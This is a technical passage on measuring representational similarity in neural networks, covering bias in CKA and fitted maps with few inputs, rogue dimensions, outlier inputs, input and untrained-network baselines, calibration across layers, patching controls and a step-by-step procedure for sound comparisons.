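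Other high similarity scores also need to be compared with scores for unrelated sentences. *LinguaMap* (2026) reports similarities of about 0.99 between English and Spanish or French in layers 6 to 55 of Qwen-3-32B, and interprets values this high as a sign of a strongly language-invariant space.

A model can also represent sentences and their translations with similar geometry but in different regions of activation space. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) uses 400,000 sentences, each in three languages, and averages the activations of Llama-3.2-1B over tokens. Most sentences were closest to the centre of their own language's cluster. CKA and PWCCA can still be high in this case, because centring each language separately removes the distance between the clusters.

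### Rotating other languages towards English

*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the difference between languages affects a model's answers by asking eight models whether 1,500 claims were true, in English and seven other languages. The smallest model, Llama-3B, had an AUC of 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic, which is close to guessing. Yet a linear probe trained on its activations for the Arabic claims reached 0.871. The model's output layer acts like a probe that fails to transfer, but the retrained probe works, as expected from re-encoding.

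They then fitted a Procrustes map from each language to English on 750 claims, including the shift between the two means. During a run, they applied the map to the activation at the answer position in up to three layers and let the model continue. The table shows the AUC on the other 750 claims, averaged over all models and the seven languages.

| Change to the activations | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
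| Shift and rotation fitted on translations | 0.853 |
| Unrestricted linear map fitted on translations | 0.786 |
| Random rotation of similar size | 0.658 |
| Shift and rotation fitted on scrambled pairs | 0.621 |

For Llama-3B in Arabic, the AUC rose from 0.523 to 0.841. An orthogonal map can't add information about a claim, so the Arabic activations must already have contained the information the output layer needed. The scrambled pairs show that matching the overall shape of the two sets of activations is not enough.

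Ahmad and colleagues had 750 pairs for layers with 3,072 to 8,192 neurons, far too few to fit an unrestricted map reliably, so that map's failure does not show that languages differ only by a rotation. They also used the truth labels to choose which layers to change, although not to fit the rotations.

### Patching with the wrong sentence

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used patching to find which layers determine the language of a translation and which determine its meaning. They took sentences that Gemma-3-4B translated well in one direction and badly in another. The prompts for both directions ended with the name of the target language and a colon. They replaced the final token's activation in the bad run with the one from the good run, one layer at a time. As a control, they used the activation from a good run on a different sentence.

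The table covers cases where the good translation was into English and the bad one was into another language. It gives the improvement in chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation, here the English one.

| Source of the patched activation | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence | 8.0 | 28.5 | 36.1 |
| Different sentence | 7.8 | 28.5 | 31.8 |

In the control, an unrelated sentence produced the jump at layer 16 just as well, so the patch there had only switched the output to English. Without the control, the jump would look as if the patch had transferred the sentence's meaning. The sentence's content began to matter at layer 17.

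A reading test with four possible answers gave the same result. When the patch came from the same question in a language where the model answered correctly, accuracy was 0.22 at layer 16 and 0.71 at layer 17. Accuracy stayed at about chance when the patch came from a different question.

The choice between specific non-English languages came later, at layer 24. Qian and Scherrer also examined closely related target languages with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a few active features. The features clearly distinguished the languages, but changing the final token's activation did not change the language of the output.

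## Statistical errors and how to guard against them

A comparison between X and Y can be misleading for four common reasons: the researcher has too few inputs, a few neurons or inputs dominate the score, the altered inputs resemble the originals before the network processes them, or the reported layer is the best of many. Shuffling the pairs can reveal a shortage of inputs or the effect of searching over layers, but it doesn't correct for dominant neurons or similar inputs.

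### Fitted maps with too few inputs

Least squares can usually fit any Y exactly when there are no more inputs than neurons, and it still overfits when there are somewhat more. Suppose Y is unrelated to X. After centring, each column of Y is a vector in N − 1 dimensions, and least squares projects it onto the D dimensions that the columns of X span. On average, the projection captures D/(N − 1) of the column's squared length.

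With 4,096 neurons and 8,192 inputs, a linear map between unrelated activations would have an R² of about 0.5 on the inputs used to fit it. On new inputs, with normally distributed activations, its R² would be about −1. A ridge penalty chosen on separate inputs would bring the R² on new inputs close to 0, the correct value. CCA overfits in the same way, as Kornblith and colleagues warned.

### Linear CKA between unrelated activations

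Linear CKA fits no map that could overfit, but it is also too high when there are few inputs. To see by how much, let X and Y be independent N × D matrices with independent standard normal entries.

- Each entry of XᵀY is a sum of N products with mean 0 and variance 1, so its expected square is N. There are D² entries, so ‖XᵀY‖² is about ND².
- The off-diagonal entries of XᵀX behave in the same way and contribute about ND². The D diagonal entries are each about N, so their squares add N²D. The total, ‖XᵀX‖², is about ND(N + D), and the same holds for Y.

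Dividing gives

CKA ≈ ND² / (ND(N + D)) = D / (N + D).

For a layer with 4,096 neurons, unrelated activations would get these scores:

| Inputs | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 |

Real activations usually score lower, because most of their variance lies in far fewer than D directions. If λᵢ is the variance along the ith principal direction, the effective dimension, or participation ratio, is

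γ = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The effective dimension γ equals D when all directions have the same variance and 1 when a single direction has all the variance. Replacing D with γ in the formula gives the score for unrelated activations with unequal variances. With 1,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 50, this score is only 0.05.

The average score over all possible shuffles of the recorded pairs is exactly √(γ_X γ_Y)/(N − 1), where γ_X and γ_Y are the effective dimensions calculated from the recorded activations. For the original and rotated versions of the running example, γ is 100/68 = 1.47, so the average is 1.47/3 = 0.49. The stretched version has the same shuffled average but scored only 0.47 with the correct pairing, so with four inputs that score is no evidence of similarity.

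The problem is worst when the rows are the tokens of a single short text, as in *The System Prompt Illusion*. If 20 tokens had activations that varied equally in 1,500 directions, unrelated activations would score 0.987, above the paper's threshold of 0.95. The actual baseline depends on the layer's effective dimension, which is easy to calculate.

### Correcting the bias

The bias comes from the diagonals of the two similarity tables, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. A diagonal entry compares an input with itself, so it is large and positive in both tables whatever the pairing. An unbiased estimator by Song and colleagues sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the centring to match. Writing K̃ and L̃ for the tables with zero diagonals and 1 for a column of ones, it is

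H(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) − 2·1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (N − 2) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((N − 1)(N − 2))] / (N(N − 3)).

The corrected score is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) H(L, L)). It needs at least four inputs, and it can be negative.

In the running example, the correction removes the bias on average, but four inputs are still too few to make any single score reliable. Over all 24 ways of pairing the original inputs with the rotated ones, it lowers the average score from 0.49 to exactly 0, but each individual score is either 1 or −0.5. With the correct pairing, the rotated, stretched and flattened versions all score 1.

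Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show how much the correction can matter with real data. They compared image networks with brain scans of three people who looked at 720 pictures. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the true pairs than for shuffled ones, and it was also high when random numbers replaced the brain data. Corrected CKA was about zero for both shuffled and random data, and small but positive for the true pairs in early visual areas.

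The correction assumes that the researcher has recorded every neuron of interest. Someone who stores only 200 of a layer's 4,096 neurons to save disk space introduces a second bias, this time downwards. Chun and colleagues calculate that, with Q neurons drawn separately for X and for Y, the corrected score is too low by a factor of about

1 / √((1 + (γ_X − 1)/Q)(1 + (γ_Y − 1)/Q)).

With an effective dimension of 300 and 200 recorded neurons, two perfectly matching sets of activations would score about 0.40. If X and Y contain the same 200 neurons, as they normally would within one network, the numerator is also biased. Chun and colleagues' own estimator handles both cases by also leaving out products that pair a neuron with itself.

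Some error remains even then, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. Chun and colleagues suggest averaging the estimates of H over independent samples before dividing. For a study of 100 short queries, this would mean averaging the numerator and each term in the denominator over the queries, then computing one ratio, instead of averaging 100 separate CKA scores.

None of these corrections reduces random variation. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) repeatedly drew subsets of images and found that linear CKA between image models was stable with 10,000 images per subset. Kernel CKA with a narrow width (σ = 0.2) still varied slightly more, even with 30,000 images per subset, probably because it depends on a few close neighbours of each image.

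The effective amount of data can also be smaller than the number of rows, because neighbouring tokens or grid positions have related activations. Setting the diagonal to zero does not remove the similarity between rows from the same input.

### A few neurons can decide the score

In language models, a few neurons often have a mean far from zero or a much larger variance than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, call these neurons rogue dimensions. The cosine of two activations is a sum with one term per neuron, xᵢyᵢ/(‖x‖‖y‖), so we can calculate each neuron's contribution. In layers 10 and 11 of the language model XLNet, one of the 768 neurons contributed over 99% of the average cosine between randomly chosen tokens.

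A large constant contribution would raise every cosine without changing which pairs have the highest cosines. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the neurons that contributed most and correlated the new cosines with the original ones across 500,000 pairs of tokens. The table gives the squared correlation.

| Model | Embedding layer, one neuron removed | Final layer, one removed | Final layer, three removed |
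|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.999 | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT | 0.999 | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa | 0.810 | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet | 0.999 | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In XLNet's final layer, one neuron almost entirely determined which tokens counted as similar. Such neurons also strongly influence linear CKA if their variance is high. A neuron with a high mean but little variance affects cosine similarity but not CKA, because centring removes the mean.

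These neurons respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, so their activations can change when an edit alters the punctuation or adds a sentence at the start. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in the first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. If an added instruction moves a query's first word out of that position, the word's activation may change a great deal regardless of the instruction's content. Leaving the first token out of both X and Y is an easy precaution.

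### Standardising or removing neurons

The simplest remedy is to standardise each neuron by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by comparing cosines between words with people's ratings of their similarity. Standardising raised the agreement in nearly every layer of all four models. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant neurons also had very high variance. Removing the top principal components generally worked, though the result depended heavily on how many they removed. Replacing each activation's values with their ranks also helped, but often less than standardising.

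With paired activations there is a further choice, because the researcher can standardise X and Y separately or use the means and standard deviations of X for both. The running example shows the difference in linear CKA. (In the flattened version, the constant neuron stays at zero.)

| Treatment | Rotated | Stretched | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring only | 1 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Both standardised with X's values | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
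| X and Y standardised separately | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

Either way, the flattened version no longer scores higher than the stretched one. But using X's values for both lowers the rotated version's score from 1 to 0.75, because standardising rescales each neuron separately, so CKA no longer ignores rotations. Standardising each set of activations with its own values looks ideal here only because the neurons happen to line up with the directions that change. It also removes any real change in a neuron's scale, so a neuron that had shrunk to a thousandth of its size would be restored to full strength.

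The network may need the neurons that a researcher removes or shrinks. To check this, Timkey and van Schijndel set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the neurons that dominated cosine had almost no effect. In BERT, the mismatch between a neuron's share of the cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller. Zeroing a rogue dimension often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary neuron did. High variance therefore doesn't show whether a neuron matters or justify discarding it, so it makes sense to report the score with and without the dominant neurons.

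Another option is to compare the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the activations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) measures how often different models agree on an input's nearest neighbours, averaging over ten samples of 1,000 inputs. Agreement was usually higher for sparse features than for the activations they came from. MAE models had looked unusually different from other image models when compared by their activations, and most of that difference disappeared with sparse features. However, the result also depends on how the autoencoder was trained, so a higher score is not necessarily more accurate.

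### A few inputs can decide it too

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when Y is a copy of X in which one group of inputs has moved a long way in a single direction. As the distance grows, linear CKA between X and Y approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/s × √γ.

Here ρ is the share of inputs in the smaller of the two groups (moved and unmoved), m is that group's mean activation in X, s is the mean squared length of all activations in X, and γ is the effective dimension of X. The formula holds because the gap between the groups eventually dominates YYᵀ, so CKA measures only how large the same gap was in X.

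The moved group can be a single input. Suppose we move the activation for one of 10,000 inputs, its original squared length was average, and the effective dimension is 100. The limit is then about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 activations are identical in X and Y.

Davari and colleagues confirmed this with a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They moved the activations of one whole class in a direction that kept the classes separate. CKA fell to almost zero, while a single linear classifier still labelled more than 90% of both the original and the altered activations correctly. Moving the activations of one image also brought CKA close to zero, but only when they were moved very far.

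They then retrained the network to change its CKA scores while keeping its outputs the same. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%.

| Retraining goal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| High CKA between first and last layers | 85.4% |
| High CKA between all layers | 85.5% |
| Low CKA between all layers | 85.4% |

The table of CKA scores between layers could even be made to look like a Christmas tree or a sword. In the network retrained for high CKA between all layers, part of one class had moved far from the other images, as the theory suggests, although the training objective did not require this. Kernel CKA could be manipulated in much the same way.

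The low scores describe the geometry correctly, since some activations really have moved, but they don't show that the network now works differently. Davari and colleagues also point out that such changes don't necessarily occur in ordinary use. An input transformation might still cause one, for example if a typo turns a few words into very rare tokens. Plotting the distance ‖x − y‖ for each pair and recomputing CKA without the most extreme pairs would reveal such a change, and takes only a few minutes.

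### Inputs that were similar all along

Adding slight noise to a photograph barely changes it, so a layer that only copied its input would give the original and noisy versions a high CKA. A layer with random weights might too. Three baselines help estimate how much of a score is due to the network's training.

- The shuffled-pair baseline matches each original with the altered version of a different input. It measures how high the score is when the two inputs in a pair have nothing to do with each other.
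- The input-level baseline applies the same score to the inputs themselves, for example to the pixels. The pixel-interpolation control described earlier is one case. For text, averaged token embeddings can take the place of pixels.
- The untrained-network baseline runs the same architecture with random weights. It measures how much similarity the architecture preserves without any learning.

If a layer's CKA is 0.95 and the pixels' CKA is 0.97, the layer may have done little more than pass on the similarity in its input, whereas if the pixels' CKA is 0.40, the layer has made the original and transformed versions more alike. Shuffled pairs could score 0.05 in both cases, so they would not distinguish between them.

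Davari and colleagues give an example of why untrained networks are a useful control. They compared an ordinary image classifier with an untrained network and with one that had memorised random labels. Both had fairly high CKA with the ordinary classifier in the early layers, although the three networks' filters looked completely different and linear probes showed that their features were not equally useful.

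Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, go further and subtract the similarity that comes from the inputs. If K₀ is the table of similarities between the raw inputs, they replace K with

K − αK₀, where α = ⟨K₀, K⟩ / ⟨K₀, K₀⟩,

and do the same for L. The brackets mean multiplying two tables entry by entry and adding up the results, so α is an ordinary regression coefficient. For CKA they also remove negative eigenvalues and rescale, because the subtraction can leave a table that no set of activations could have produced. RSA doesn't need this step.

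The correction lowered CKA from 0.99 to 0.43 in the first layer of two networks with heavily randomised weights, but only from 0.95 to 0.72 between a pretrained network and a fine-tuned version of it. This reversed the order of the two scores, so that the fine-tuned pair scored higher than the randomised pair, as expected. The demonstration used only 20 images, so part of the 0.99 may be small-sample bias.

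Better evidence comes from a larger test, in which Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on texts in different languages and compared each version with the original model. They expected CKA to be higher for languages closer to English, the main language of pretraining. The rank correlation between CKA and closeness to English was −0.23 before the correction and 0.72 after it. The correction hardly helped predict which image classifiers would have similar accuracy on corrupted images (0.139 against 0.145).

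The method of Cui and colleagues assumes that two networks receive the same inputs. Original and transformed inputs give two input tables, and a natural extension is to subtract each from its own activation table. The correction also assumes that input similarity adds to the rest of the measured similarity. This is less plausible in deep layers, where the correction helped less. If a layer copies its input, nothing remains after the subtraction and the score is undefined. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that similarity between inputs is sometimes part of what a researcher wants to measure. This is the case when studying whether a layer preserves its input, so the plain input-level baseline is preferable there.

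### Reporting the best of many layers

Researchers often compute a score at every layer and report the highest. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and each layer's score has a 5% chance of exceeding some threshold by luck. If the scores were independent, at least one would exceed it 81% of the time. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real figure is lower, but it still rises with the number of layers.

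*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrects for this by shuffling the pairs and repeating the entire search. For one network, the procedure would be as follows.

1. Compute the score at every layer with the true pairs and note the highest, T.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, using the same shuffle at every layer, and note the highest score again.
3. Repeat this 200 times.
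4. Sort all 201 values, including T, and take the 191st as the threshold τ. This corresponds to a 5% significance level.
5. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if this is negative, for scores with a maximum of 1.

The p-value is the share of the 201 values that are at least as high as T. Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, calibrating each layer separately and then taking the highest result still gave inflated scores.

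Calibration can change a score considerably. If the threshold is 0.80, a CKA of 0.85 becomes 0.25. The same steps work for a single layer, without the search, and they apply to any score, including those that have no known bias correction. For linear CKA, the result closely matched the existing correction.

Gröger and colleagues used the method to re-examine the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even between vision and language models. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images and reported the best pair of layers for each model pair. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's ability.

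| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

More capable models tend to be wider and deeper, and both width and depth raise uncalibrated CKA, even between unrelated activations. Agreement on each input's k nearest neighbours has a much lower chance level, which does not depend on width. For N inputs it is k/(N − 1), or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They describe the trend in CKA as having disappeared, but the correlation was still 0.45. Setting all scores below the threshold to zero may also have weakened it.

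Calibration has two limitations here. It tests whether X and Y are completely unrelated, but we usually know they are related when each row of Y comes from a slightly altered copy of the input behind the same row of X. A tiny p-value is then almost guaranteed, and the input-level baseline is more informative. Calibration also assumes that the rows are interchangeable. If the rows are tokens or grid positions, or if one sentence has several paraphrases, the shuffle has to keep rows from the same original sentence or image together. In the running example, 4 of the 24 possible pairings give the rotated version a CKA of 1, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/6 even for a perfect match.

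### Testing scores against behaviour

Calibration shows whether a score is higher than chance, but not whether it responds to changes that matter. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, checked this by making known changes to activations and measuring the effect on a probe. One of their tests applies directly to comparisons within a single network. They deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until each score showed a bigger difference than it did between two BERTs trained from different random weights.

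| Score | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe classified film reviews as positive or negative, initially with 80% accuracy, where chance was 50%. By the time CKA detected the change, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance. PWCCA was the most sensitive measure, but it also reacted strongly to differences that hardly affected the probe. The PWCCA distance between layer 7 in two separately trained BERTs was larger than the distance between layer 7 and any other layer in the same BERT.

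Ding and colleagues then ranked many versions of each network in two ways, by distance from the most accurate version and by difference in accuracy from it. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the two rankings.

| What varied | Measure of behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run and layer | Probe, film reviews | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Training run and deleted components | Probe, film reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
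| Fine-tuning run | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Procrustes alignment was always close to the best, which is a reason to include it alongside CKA. However, no score predicted the differences in the last two rows well. The result was similar for image classifiers, where neither Procrustes distance nor CKA had a correlation above 0.06 with accuracy on corrupted photographs.

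Later tests have not identified a best measure either. Klabunde and colleagues report that *ReSi* compared more than 20 measures with differences in accuracy, individual predictions and output probabilities, and that none was consistently best. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares CKA with the performance of networks joined by a trained map. On artificial inputs that one network represents in the same way as real ones, CKA could differ markedly from the stitching result. Balogh and Jelasity showed that trained maps have problems too, so this disagreement alone does not establish that CKA was wrong.

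High similarity between networks isn't a sign of quality either. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical networks on separate noisy datasets from the same source and measured whether neighbours in one were neighbours in the other. For simple linear networks they derived the correlation between the two learned representations. With α training examples per input dimension and a signal-to-noise ratio S, it is

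S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1, and αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1.

With equal amounts of signal and noise (S = 1), the correlation is 0.17 at α = 0.5, falls towards 0 as α approaches 1, and rises to 0.5 at α = 2 and 0.8 at α = 5. More training data can therefore make two networks less alike, especially near the point where they have just enough capacity to fit their data exactly. Umar and Laio found the same dip in nonlinear networks and on real classification tasks. Less noise always increased similarity, but more similar networks did not always perform better on new data. These results concern the data used for training, not the number of inputs used for the comparison. They are a reason not to rank models by similarity without considering how much data each was trained on and how noisy it was.

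Before choosing a similarity score, a researcher studying one network can run a small version of Ding and colleagues' test. The researcher makes a series of changes of known size, either by deleting components from X in steps or by gradually strengthening the input transformation. If the network's answers get worse while the score stays flat, the score is unsuitable for that layer and task.

### A procedure for a sound comparison

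1. Decide in advance which transformation, layers, positions and behaviour to study, and which result would count as invariance, re-encoding or lost information.
2. Split the data by source input into training, validation and test sets. An original and all its altered versions belong in the same set, together with all their tokens or grid positions. To claim that a result holds for new kinds of rewording, hold out whole kinds as well.
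3. Compare the number of source inputs with the number of neurons and with the effective dimension. Calculate the score that unrelated activations would get, and collect more inputs or pool the activations if it is high.
4. Look for neurons with extreme means or variances and for inputs that moved unusually far. Repeat the analysis without them and report both results.
5. Measure the shift between the means of X and Y before centring. For fitted maps and probes, take all means and standard deviations from the training set.
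6. Fit maps in both directions, choose the penalty on the validation set, and report held-out R² against both the mean and the unchanged activations.
7. Compute bias-corrected CKA and at least one score with different weaknesses, such as Procrustes similarity. To estimate uncertainty, draw subsets of source inputs without replacement, since a duplicated input brings back the bias that the correction removes.
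8. Repeat every measurement on shuffled pairs, on the raw inputs and on an untrained copy of the network.
9. Choose the best layer on the validation set and report its result on the test set. If there is too little data for this, repeat the whole search on shuffled pairs, including any search over positions, penalties or prompts.
10. For a particular label, test both a transferred and a retrained probe, with control labels to measure memorisation.
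11. Patch activations, or pass a map's predictions to the later layers, to find out whether the difference affects the network's output. Include a patch from an unrelated input as a control.
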